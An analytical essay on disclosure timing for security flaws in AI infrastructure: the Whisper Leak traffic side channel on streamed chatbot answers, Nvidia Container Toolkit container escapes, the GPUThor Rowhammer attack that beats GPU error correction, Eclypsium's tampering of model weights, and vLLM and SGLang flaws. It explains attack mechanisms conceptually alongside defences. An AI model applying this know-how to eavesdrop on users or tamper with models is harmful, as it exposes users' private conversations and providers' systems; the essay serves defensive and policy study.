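OpenAI's fix exposed part of the secret before Microsoft's announcement in November. The fix added a field named "obfuscation" to OpenAI's streamed messages, and customers' software had to be able to read that field. *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of OpenAI's programmer documentation, says the field's random characters protect against "certain side-channel attacks". McDonald and Bar Or looked up the change in OpenAI's public code on 12 September, eight weeks before the announcement. Anyone else could have done the same and guessed that packet sizes were a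 problem at OpenAI and probably at its competitors.

Microsoft employees discovered the attack, and Microsoft's cloud sold access to models that the attack worked on. The employees included their employer's poor results, reporting that DeepSeek R1 on Azure scored 99.9%, among the worst of all. But Microsoft was the last of the four named companies to deploy a fix, and publication followed within weeks. Under a 90-day deadline like the one Google Project Zero was then using, the attack would have become public by the end of September, while Azure was still exposed.

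McDonald and Bar Or say they waited to give willing vendors time to act, and there is no evidence that they chose the disclosure date to suit Azure. An outside researcher would have been freer to hold Microsoft to an earlier date. Microsoft also tested its own fix and said the attack no longer posed a practical risk. In its announcement, it listed itself among the providers that had deployed mitigations and advised users to prefer such providers.

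### Three partial defences

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences. The scores below are for GPT-4o mini, which they picked because the attack worked well on it and the defences worked poorly.

| Defence | What the provider does | Attack score before and after | Cost | What the eavesdropper still sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | A little bandwidth | Timing, and roughly how much text arrives overall |
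| Token batching | Sends five tokens together | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in bigger chunks | The size and timing of each batch |
| Packet injection | Mixes fake packets with the real ones | 98.1% to 93.3% | Usually two to three times the traffic | A noisier record of sizes and timing |

The researchers tested padding on the live Azure service and simulated the other two defenses on recorded traffic. Batching did much better on most of the other models, where sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But the attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time.

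McDonald and Bar Or argue that a defence that still leaves the attack with a score of 93% probably makes it impractical with current techniques. This is plausible because a few false alarms are enough to ruin a search for something rare. The score would be less reassuring if the attacker were an internet provider that could collect far more training data than they did.

On the podcast, McDonald advised providers to combine padding with batches of about ten tokens. Modern models generate text so quickly that users would hardly notice the batching. Bar Or preferred not to stream when nobody is waiting to read the text, such as when a program labels files in the background. OpenAI turns padding on by default, but lets customers switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

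A provider's padding also protects only part of the route. The writing assistant described earlier receives padded messages from a provider, extracts the text and streams it to the user from its own server. Unless its developers add padding again, an eavesdropper on the user's Wi-Fi sees the unpadded token lengths.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a GPT-based chatbot that they built on Next.js, a popular web framework. A classifier analysed the chatbot's traffic and picked the correct topic out of ten for 92% of medical conversations and 89% of legal ones. When they observed traffic directly from OpenAI's API, where tokens arrived in groups, accuracy was 73% for medical conversations and 81% for legal ones. They examined seven common ways of building a chat service and found full defences only in the big vendors' own chatbots.

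People who run open models on their own machines have the same problem. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten such models. Their classifier identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They did not test the commercial services that had added padding, so the result is evidence about ordinary streaming and does not show how well those fixes work.

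### Whom does further delay protect?

McDonald and Bar Or had to choose a single disclosure date for all the providers, because explaining how the attack works on Mistral would also explain how it works on the others. They could not give each company its own deadline, as researchers can when separate products have separate flaws. Publishing early would expose the customers of companies still working on a fix, but waiting for every company would keep all customers uninformed until the slowest one finished.

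The delay until October clearly helped customers of the four companies that were preparing fixes. It is harder to say whom a longer delay would have helped. If a provider has refused to act, its customers will be just as exposed in a year, and secrecy only keeps them from knowing it. The case is less clear for providers that haven't replied, since some may be working on a fix without saying so and others may act only once customers complain.

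The best argument for waiting longer is that publication helps people who could not have developed the attack themselves. A curious colleague on the office network can now download code that took two specialists months to write. Customers of the providers that refused bear the risk, though they had no say in the refusal and many will never read a security blog. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack, which might suggest that secrecy was working.

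That last point is weak, because an eavesdropper who only listens leaves no trace. The attackers that McDonald and Bar Or worry about most, governments and internet providers, already have access to the traffic and can hire people to analyse it. They could also have learned from published attacks. When Whisper Leak came out, the 2024 attack had been public, with code, for more than a year and a half, and Zhang and colleagues had published their own attack on streamed conversations a month earlier, in October 2025.

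Delay also does harm here that it does not do with most software flaws. Bar Or pointed out on the podcast that somebody could be recording encrypted traffic now to classify it later. A fix protects only the conversations that come after it, so with every month that the attack went undisclosed, an eavesdropper could have stored more traffic from users who might have been more careful if they had known.

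Users could also act without their provider's help. Microsoft advised them to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, choose services that do not stream, or change provider. The researchers do not describe notifying the developers of chat apps, who could add padding themselves, and publication was probably the only practical way to reach them all.

Publishing in November therefore seems right, and September would have been defensible. What was published is more questionable. Releasing the code helped app developers and the remaining providers test their own services, but it also helped eavesdroppers, and delaying the trained classifiers by a few months would have harmed users little. Providers' names would have been more useful to the public. All the paper's main results date from before the fixes, so a reader in November could learn which four companies had acted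 but not which of the others were still leaking. A list of the providers that refused to act would not have settled that either, since a service that sends long batches may be fairly safe without a fix. Users needed a new test of every service after the October fixes, with each provider named in the published results.

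## Nvidia Container Toolkit: exploit details held back after the patch

The Nvidia Container Toolkit flaw that Wiz, a cloud security company, reported in September 2024 was closer to the Xen cases than to Whisper Leak, which required a separate decision from every company that streamed answers. Nvidia could write one patch, but everyone who ran the toolkit had to install it. Wiz announced the flaw within days of the patch and withheld the method of attack for another four and a half months, but somebody else had a working exploit within three weeks.

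### How a container reaches the GPU

Every container starts from an image, a file that holds its contents. Many AI services let customers supply their own images, and may run different customers' containers on the same machine, called the host. The barrier between containers is weaker than the one a hypervisor such as Xen provides.

Each time a container starts, the Nvidia Container Toolkit connects it to the GPU and adds the driver files it needs. Wiz explains that the toolkit does this from the host, before the container's main security restrictions take effect, and that some of the files it handles come from the customer's image. A mistake in this process can let whoever wrote the image break out of the container and into the host, which researchers call a container escape.

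To attack a workstation, an attacker has to trick its user into running a malicious container image. On a shared GPU server, the attacker can sign up as a customer and run the image themselves. Once the image gives them access to the host, they may be able to read other customers' models, prompts and keys, and use the provider's credentials to reach the rest of the service.

### When the provider can fix everything itself

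Wiz began studying the toolkit after breaking into three AI services: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Its researchers uploaded malicious models to these services, escaped the containers running them and moved through each service, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024).

Wiz researchers attacked Hugging Face using pickle, a common format for model files that can contain code. Loading the file ran their commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they found credentials that could have given access to other customers' models. Wiz published the attack on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*, and Hugging Face announced at the same time that it had resolved all the issues involved.

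Wiz reported in *The risk in malicious AI models* that the flaw at Replicate exposed every customer's prompts and results. Wiz told Replicate about the flaw in January 2024. Replicate fully mitigated it within 24 hours, according to Plushcap's summary of *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. Replicate published the disclosure on 23 May (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024).

SAP took longer to fix its flaws. Security Affairs' *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers' data* dates Wiz's report to 25 January and the completed repairs to 15 May, 111 days later. SecurityWeek's *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* counts five flaws, some of which Wiz reported in February. Wiz published its findings in July.

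Once each company had fixed its own servers, Wiz's attacks no longer worked there, so Wiz could describe the Hugging Face attack step by step without endangering Hugging Face's customers. Microsoft's *Mitigating SSRF vulnerabilities impacting Azure Machine Learning* (2024) covers a similar case, in which Microsoft fixed its own service within weeks of reports from Wiz and another firm, Tenable, and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

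Publication could still matter to people outside the repaired service. Part of the Hugging Face attack relied on a weak default setting in an AWS container service, and Wiz described that setting as fairly common. Other companies with the setting had to change it themselves, and Wiz published the fix along with the attack method.

SAP's customers had a reason to want the news sooner, because the flaws gave access to their credentials for other cloud services, including AWS and Azure. SAP's fix would not have invalidated credentials an attacker had already copied, but customers who knew of the risk could have replaced them. The wait from May to July seems to have protected no one, and the same seems true of most of Replicate's four-month wait.

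### The September patch

During these tests, Wiz noticed that AI providers often ran different customers' containers on the same GPU. It began studying whether the GPU itself could leak data between containers, but put that question aside when it saw how many ways the toolkit might let a container escape.

The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, lay in the short gap between when the toolkit checked that certain files belonged to the container and when it attached them. During that gap, a specially made image could change what the file names pointed to, so that the toolkit attached the host's files instead. The attacker could then read everything on the host and from there take control of it.

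Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and Nvidia acknowledged the report two days later. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2024) is dated 25 September, which puts the patch 24 days after the report. Wiz gives the date as 26 September. Time zones probably explain the difference, since OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) shows that the catalogue entry appeared at 05:45 UTC on the 26th, when it was still the 25th in California.

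In its first post, Wiz named the vulnerable versions, explained what an attacker could gain and estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. It advised operators to start patching with machines that ran images from untrusted sources. It left out how to build the malicious image, to give organisations time to patch, and promised to publish the remaining details "in short order".

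Operators did not need the withheld exploit details to tell whether they were exposed. They could check the toolkit's version number and whether they used the Container Device Interface (CDI), which connected devices to containers without using the faulty code.

AWS and its customers needed time to patch. AWS's *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), published on 1 October, said that patched machine images were available for several container services but that customers had to move their own servers to them. One image's version number contains the date 28 September, three days after Nvidia's bulletin, so AWS probably had no useful head start, at least for that service.

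Other providers may have had advance notice. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe using the flaw against Replicate and DigitalOcean while it was new. At Replicate they reached a central database that handled customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean they obtained credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. They worked with both companies on repairs but give no dates. If the two companies heard before 25 September, it was because Wiz had chosen them as targets, which is about as arbitrary as CloudFlare's early warning of Heartbleed.

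### The patch that needed another patch

Nvidia's security team then discovered that the September patch had not fully fixed the vulnerability. Wiz later gave this as a reason for withholding the details for so long, since fully explaining the first flaw would have helped attackers find what was still exploitable.

Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a second fix on 11 February 2025, under a new identifier, CVE-2025-23359. Wiz had published its full account by the next day, 140 days after the first bulletin, when The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2025) covered the bypass.

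The second, blunter fix stopped the toolkit from attaching the risky group of files by default, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). Nvidia warned that this could affect some applications, and offered a switch that restored the old behaviour but removed the protection.

Outsiders had found the same gap. Yupeng's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), a message to a public mailing list on 14 February, credits Lei Wang of Huawei with the discovery. Dre Cura of the security company Trend Micro reported it to Nvidia on 11 February, the day of the bulletin, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit mount_files...* (2025). Trend Micro came across the gap while reviewing the September patch, which it was already analysing in October (Trend Micro, *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*), and an attacker could have found it the same way.

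An operator who had installed the September patch and checked the version number would have felt safe until February. Wiz does not say when Nvidia realised that the patch was incomplete, so this false reassurance may have lasted weeks or months. Nvidia could have published a short warning and advised operators to switch to CDI, which avoided both flaws. An early warning looks like the better choice, even though attackers would have learned from it that a flaw remained, because capable people were studying the patch anyway.

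### Full details after two days

Wiz handled the next toolkit flaw it found, CVE-2025-23266, differently. It demonstrated the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek. The toolkit ran a helper program on the host with high privileges, and the helper accepted settings from the customer's image. An attacker could use those settings to make the helper run malicious code. Switching to CDI did not protect some older versions.

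Nvidia announced the fix on 15 July. On 17 July Wiz published *NVIDIAScape*, which contained the complete three-line exploit. Amazon released its notice for Amazon Linux, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025), the same day, so operators who waited for it had no time to patch before the exploit was public. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* gives Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments.

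| Flaw | Reported | Fix | Full account | Time from fix to full account | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate | January 2024 | Within 24 hours | 23 May 2024 | About four months | Replicate |
| SAP AI Core | From 25 January 2024 | 15 May 2024 | July 2024 | About two months | SAP |
| Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | 1 September 2024 | 25 September 2024 (incomplete) | By 12 February 2025 | 140 days | Every operator |
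| Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | Date not public | 11 February 2025 | By 12 February 2025 | About one day | Every operator |
| Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | 17 May 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Two days | Every operator |

For hosted services, the longest delays in publishing details came after the provider had finished its repairs, when attackers could no longer use those details against the service. For CVE-2025-23266, Wiz withheld exploit details for two days after the patch, although operators still had to install it. If withholding details is meant to give people time to install a patch, the delay should have been longer for CVE-2025-23266 than for the hosted services.

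### How much time did withholding buy?

The toolkit is open source, so anyone could compare the old and patched code to see what Nvidia had changed. The catalogue entry for CVE-2024-0132 also listed the type of mistake. With that information, a skilled reader could start working out the exploit without Wiz's help.

*CVE-2024-0132 PoC*, by a researcher using the name ssst0n3, includes a log of a successful container escape on 15 October 2024, 20 days after Nvidia's bulletin. cvefeed's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists the exploit's repository as created the same day. A second repository, created on 20 December, was advertised as a "fully weaponized" version. EIP's *CVE-2024-0132* classifies both exploits as working.

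A repository's creation date does not prove that the public could see it that day. Wiz's silence kept a ready-made exploit from less skilled attackers for 20 days if both repositories were public from the start, or 86 days if only the second was. Either way, the last eight weeks of silence did little to protect operators who had never installed the September patch. The bypass was a better reason to stay silent during those weeks, because it put even operators who had patched at risk.

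Holding back exploit details for twenty days is still useful. AWS customers had two weeks to move to patched machines between the company's notice and the first known exploit. The same delay would probably help less now that attackers can build exploits much faster.

There is no public evidence that criminals used CVE-2024-0132 during the 140 days. S2W's *Quick Overview of NVIDIA Container Toolkit Escape Vulnerability* (28 February 2025) found no known cases. According to OpenCVE's record, CISA had not added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities by mid-2026.

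This is only mildly reassuring. CISA separately rated exploitation as "none", but did so on the day the flaw became public, and EIP still displayed that rating in 2026 beside the working exploits. A provider might also miss an escape, or notice one and not report it. Even if nobody attacked, Wiz's decision to withhold details may not be the reason, because a usable exploit was probably available for much of the period.

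Wiz does not explain why it dropped the delay in 2025. It may have decided that attackers could work out such a simple exploit from the patch almost immediately. Operators who could not upgrade could also turn off the faulty feature. But even unskilled attackers can use a three-line exploit, and operators did not need to see it to turn the feature off. Wiz could have published the affected versions and the workaround in July and withheld the exploit for another two or three weeks, with almost no harm to defenders.

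## GPUThor: a memory attack on GPUs with no software patch

In April 2026, a University of Toronto team told Nvidia about a weakness in the memory chips on some of its cards. Unlike the flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, this weakness cannot be removed by a software update. The team still kept the attack secret for almost four months and planned to withhold the attack code for nearly three more.

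### How reading memory can change it

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed tightly in rows. The charge leaks away, so the card refreshes every row about 30 times a second. Reading one row repeatedly makes the rows beside it leak faster, and enough reads between two refreshes flip some of their bits. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access.

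Memory chip makers added a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get round it by also reading many decoy rows, so that the defence loses track of the rows next to their target.

An inference server has two obvious targets. One is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because flipping a single bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one. The other is the page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. Flipping a bit there can give the attacker's program access to somebody else's data, and eventually to the host computer's memory.

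Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits alongside the data. On the Nvidia cards in this case, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. ECC can repair one flipped bit in such a block and detect, but not repair, two. Three flips can look like one, and the card then changes the wrong bit and keeps running.

This works well while flips are rare. A gigabyte contains about 67 million of these blocks. If *k* flips land in it at random, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

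*k*² / (2 × 67 million).

At 16 flips per gigabyte, that is about two in a million, so ECC would almost certainly correct them all. But a thousand times as many flips would produce a million times as many pairs.

### Three attacks in just over a year

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. On a card shared between users, the attack severely reduced the accuracy of another user's model, which had been about 80%. It produced only 16 flips per gigabyte, and error-correcting code (ECC) stopped it.

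Nvidia said in a July 2025 security notice that the tested card had ECC switched off and that enabling it "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). The company recommended ECC for several generations of workstation and data-centre cards, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

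The Toronto researchers and new collaborators followed with *GPUBreach* (2026), which used bit flips in the page tables to gain control of the GPU's memory and then of the host. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that the researchers could also copy a language model's weights and quietly make a model less accurate.

GPUBreach worked even when the host used an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It bypassed this limit by exploiting bugs in Nvidia's driver. Schneier noted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two other teams independently demonstrated host takeovers in April 2026, but only with the IOMMU off.

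ECC still seemed an adequate defence, although Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reported that it could only slow GDDRHammer, an attack developed by one of the other teams. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, treat ECC as sufficient against every earlier GPU attack.

Those earlier attacks put about as much effort into decoy rows as into the rows that did the damage. GPUThor concentrates on the damaging rows and times its reads to evade the chip's defence, so it hammers those rows up to 6.6 times as intensely. Lin and colleagues first measured the effect with ECC off, on four banks (sections of memory) per card.

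| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Time to take over the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 1.1 minutes |

With GPUHammer's reading pattern, the same takeover of the A6000 took almost 22 hours. The formula predicts about 266 pairs of flips for the A5000, which roughly matches the 306 the team counted. So GPUThor only needed to cause many more flips to get two in one block, and didn't need a special trick for placing them. The A5000 also had two blocks with three flips.

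### With error correction on

The team ran GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which it owned. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) therefore wrongly reports that the researchers took over hosts with all four cards while ECC was enabled.

On the A6000, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, or about one per hour of hammering. News reports in August gave a rate of one every two hours, based on a single bank. Each error kills every program on the card and forces a reset. If a cloud provider takes 0.3 hours to restore the machine, an attacker who repeats the attack can keep it offline for about five and a half hours a day.

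Lin and colleagues also found one triple flip, which ECC miscorrected without reporting an error. They used it to take control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, they could also use some of the detected errors, because the card kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting one. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes.

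In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack "partially effective" and this kind of attack largely theoretical. That is fair in the hardest case, with both protections on, because the takeover depends on one rare error on one card and the researchers assumed that nobody else was using the card. It is much less fair when ECC is off, because an attacker then needs about a minute.

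The affected cards are workstation models, which smaller GPU clouds also rent out. The team found no bit flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30. The A30 uses HBM, the stacked memory found in Nvidia's biggest AI chips.

Lin and colleagues infer from the design of the A100, a data-centre chip, that triple flips would also get past its ECC, but nobody has shown that GPUThor can cause such flips there. A different reading pattern might still work on the cards that passed.

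### Who was told, and what they did

- 29 April 2026: the team told Nvidia. It also told Google, Microsoft and AWS, but gives no separate date for them.
- 21 August: Nvidia issued a security notice, according to The Next Web.
- 25 August: the embargo that Nvidia had requested ended and the paper came out, 118 days after the report.
- 15 November: the planned release date for the attack code, 82 days after the paper and 200 days after the report.

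It is unclear whether the code appeared on schedule.

CyberInsider (2026) reports that Nvidia acknowledged bit flips on the four cards and advised customers to keep ECC on but not to treat it as a complete defence. The company also recommended using an IOMMU, watching for memory errors and reconsidering which customers share a GPU. Nvidia did not assign a CVE, which is understandable because Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips. But operators who track flaws by CVE number could easily miss the notice.

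Google, Microsoft and AWS seem to have said nothing publicly about what they did in response. Google had, however, paid the team a bounty for GPUBreach, which the researchers reported to the same four companies in November 2025, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. It is also unclear whether the three cloud companies used the affected cards in their own fleets. If they did not, the early warning may have protected few of their customers.

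The team rented A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards from a provider whose customers could not follow even Nvidia's 2025 advice, because they had no way to enable ECC. Lin and colleagues notified this provider too, but do not name it. They also do not say when they told it or whether it has since turned ECC on, which would have stopped the one-minute version of the attack. Naming the provider would have let its customers ask whether ECC was now on.

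### What a provider can do without a patch

The cheapest response is to change settings. Turning on ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, which is a real cost for a company that sells computing by the hour. Turning on the IOMMU blocks the easier route to the host. Updating the driver also helps, because Nvidia can fix the kind of driver bugs that GPUBreach exploited, though it cannot fix the memory.

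Providers can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which can signal an attack because GPUThor normally causes many single flips before it causes a useful double or triple one. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter largely stops working after a few thousand errors, and that a silent triple flip does not trigger the mechanism that retires damaged rows.

The monitoring software can also have flaws. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes a bug in DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that reports memory errors and other data about GPUs. Attackers could crash the tool over the internet without a password, leaving operators unable to see those errors. Researchers at the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers where the tool was open to anyone. Nvidia gave the bug a CVE and released a fix.

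A more expensive option is to stop putting different customers on the same card, which The Next Web points out raises the price of rented GPU time. This protects one customer's model from another's bit flips, but it may not be enough if customers run in containers on one host, because an attacker with their own card might still take over the machine. A customer who rents the whole machine has no neighbours who could attack them, but still has to worry about untrusted code, such as a model downloaded from the internet.

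The last option is to replace the cards. Nvidia recommends its data-centre products to customers who need more assurance, which is reasonable given the test results, though Nvidia profits from the advice. Newer data-centre chips can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so one customer's attack would not crash other customers' programs.

Attackers could also force a card's replacement. The team's A6000 flagged itself as defective after nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours. This made the card eligible for exchange under Nvidia's warranty policy, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a free replacement.

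Smaller operators had to start from the public notice. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, sent its members an advisory dated 25 August, the day the embargo ended. OSG asked them to list their GPUs and check ECC and the IOMMU, starting with shared machines. Its pool had previously included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use the same type of memory as the affected cards but are not confirmed to be vulnerable. The risk also depends on the memory chip, the machine and its settings, so OSG could not simply compare its inventory with a list of four models.

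### Eclypsium's tampered answers

In October 2026, Eclypsium, a hardware security company in Portland, demonstrated another way to change a running model's weights. It gave the research first to CNN, whose report Scripps News carried as *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. After the tampering, one model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

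For this attack, an intruder first needs access to one of the small computers that help run a data centre's servers, and certain security settings have to be off. They can then read and rewrite the model directly in less than a minute, without relying on faulty memory. They can choose which answers to change, whereas a Rowhammer attacker has to work with whichever bits happen to flip.

Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It added that strong protections on memory access can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that reach memory directly, which supports Nvidia's claim that the findings were not new.

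But a known method can still work wherever operators have left the protections off. Eclypsium said that the controls' effectiveness depends on how operators configure them, and that it was working with Nvidia on this. It also briefed the US National Security Agency and CISA.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) promotes the company's product for detecting tampered firmware. That doesn't make the demonstration wrong. However, an exclusive news story is a poor way to reach the people who can change the settings that block the attack. If Nvidia is right that the method was already known, there was little reason to keep the details from operators. A public checklist of those settings would have been more useful to them than the Taiwan example.

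### What does delay achieve when no fix is coming?

Processor makers kept Meltdown and Spectre secret while they prepared patches. A complete fix for GPUThor needs stronger error correction or better defences built into future memory, and cards already in use will never get either. An embargo could not reasonably last until providers have replaced all of those cards.

A shorter delay can still be worthwhile, because operators can change settings and move customers to other machines. Early publication in April 2026 would also have been unusually dangerous, because the GPUBreach exploit code was already public by the 27th. The team built its takeover for GPUs with ECC turned off by replacing the part of that code that hammers the memory, and a skilled attacker who learned the new reading pattern could have done the same.

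It is hard to see why this needed 118 days. Under the 90-day deadline that Google Project Zero was then using, the attack would have become public on 28 July. Nvidia may have spent the time testing other cards, but the resulting advice is mostly familiar precautions. Until August, operators who had followed the 2025 notice had good reason to believe that ECC was enough, though Nvidia had known since April that it was not.

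Other researchers were also getting close to the same idea, so Nvidia could not count on secrecy for long. The GDDRHammer team had tried uneven reading patterns on GPUs, though it got its best results with an even one. A third team, which developed the GeForge attack, believed it was using an uneven pattern, but Lin and colleagues think the GPU had merged most of the attack's repeated reads.

Nvidia could have warned operators in a short notice in May that ECC alone might not protect GDDR6 cards, and advised them to turn on the IOMMU and stop sharing cards between customers. Attackers would have learned that ECC could be beaten, but not how. This would have revealed little, since researchers had beaten ECC on ordinary computer memory years earlier. The full paper could then have waited until late July or August.

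Withholding the code after publishing the paper is easier to defend. The paper explains the method, so a capable team could rebuild the attack, but it would have to repeat much delicate work on real cards. Less skilled attackers would probably have to wait. After the GDDRHammer attack, Sims wrote that nobody had reported criminals using Rowhammer, so there was no sign that operators urgently needed the code to study ongoing attacks.

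However, the 82 days seem to have had little to do with how long operators needed. The planned release date was the first day of the conference where the team would present its paper. The researchers could instead have asked the notified providers how many machines still had ECC or the IOMMU off, and set the date accordingly.

Withholding the code also makes it harder for defenders to test their hardware. An operator has to hammer an untested card to find out whether its bits flip, so a diagnostic tool would have to contain the most dangerous part of the attack. A program that only checked whether ECC and the IOMMU were on would be safe to release with the paper. It would find the machines that an attacker could take over in a minute, though it would not show whether a machine's memory was vulnerable.

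## Open-source inference engines: GRIEF, LMDeploy and NEAR AI

The GPUThor team could keep its attack secret for months partly because Nvidia had no patch to publish. Developers of an open-source inference engine can often write a patch within days, but they have to publish it as code that attackers can study, and they cannot warn every operator first.

### Copied code and crowded inboxes

A patch to one project can put users of another at risk. In October 2024 Meta fixed a flaw in its Llama framework that let attackers run code hidden in pickle-format data sent over the network. Avi Lumelsky of Oligo Security later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang and three other engines, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025). Developers had copied at least some of it directly. SGLang's developers credit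 vLLM in their file, and the company Modular borrowed from both. Anyone who understood Meta's patch could have searched other engines for the same mistake.

Oligo published its findings in November 2025, thirteen months after Meta's patch. By then Nvidia and Modular had fixed their engines. vLLM still contained the faulty code but no longer used it by default, SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had no fix. As with Whisper Leak, the finder had to pick one publication date for projects at very different stages of fixing the problem.

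Maintainers also have more reports to handle than they used to. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, described the problem in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Those projects cap embargoes at 90 days, but their processes were "bursting at the seams" from the number of reports. Stanley agreed with another participant in the discussion that people who go public should at least also use their AI to write a possible patch.

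### How vLLM and SGLang handle reports

vLLM asks researchers to report flaws through a private form on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A four-person team then assesses the report, works with the maintainers on a fix and drafts an advisory. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, the project publishes the fix in a new release and then the advisory, and tries to keep the gap between any public information and the release as short as possible.

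As of April 2026, vLLM's security policy sorted flaws into four levels, which roughly follow CVSS, a standard severity score from 0 to 10.

| Level | Typical flaw | Usual score | Advance notice possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker can take over the server through the network without any privileges | 9.0 or more | Yes |
| High | An attacker can run code, but only in certain setups or with some existing access | 7.0 to 8.9 | Yes |
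| Moderate | An attacker can disrupt the service but not steal data or run code | 4.0 to 6.9 | Yes |
| Low | Minor problems, with side channels given as an example | Below 4.0 | No |

Putting side channels in the lowest level seems questionable for an engine that many customers share. A timing difference that lets one customer guess another's prompt may do more harm than a brief outage, but under this policy hosting companies would normally get no early warning of it.

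For the other three levels, vLLM may email selected organisations, typically a few days before the release. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced the scheme in August 2025, when only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. By April 2026, it was open to organisations that ship or use vLLM, so inference providers could apply. These organisations have to meet at least one of three conditions: a substantial internal deployment, an established security team with compliance measures, or regular contributions to the project.

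Companies that ship an inference engine can pass on the patch and also explain how the flaw affects their own products. When vLLM had a flaw in how machines running it communicate, Red Hat told customers in *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) that its products confined this traffic to an isolated network by default. vLLM's developers could not have told each operator whether its network was set up safely.

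vLLM's rules are looser than Xen's. They do not define "substantial" or name the members, and the team decides each application individually. A small provider that the team rejects therefore cannot easily tell whether it accepted a similar competitor.

The policy also doesn't make clear whether a hosting company may patch its own servers before publication, a question that divided Xen's members in 2014. vLLM can remove members that "release fixes" early. This probably refers to publishing the fixes, but a cautious provider might read it as a ban on installing them. The project should state that members may patch early, because a few days' notice does little for a hosting company that can't use the time to patch.

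SGLang also receives private reports through GitHub, but in 2026 several finders struggled to get a response. Antiproof reported three flaws to the project on 10 March, and another firm published an overlapping flaw the next day. CERT/CC contacted SGLang on 2 April and got no reply. It published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) on 18 May, 46 days after contacting the project, while the flaws were still unpatched.

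CERT/CC had already published another SGLang flaw in April, after getting neither a response nor a patch, and it published six more without patches on 30 July. Some of the six let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Another let an attacker copy the model's weights if the operator had not set any access keys.

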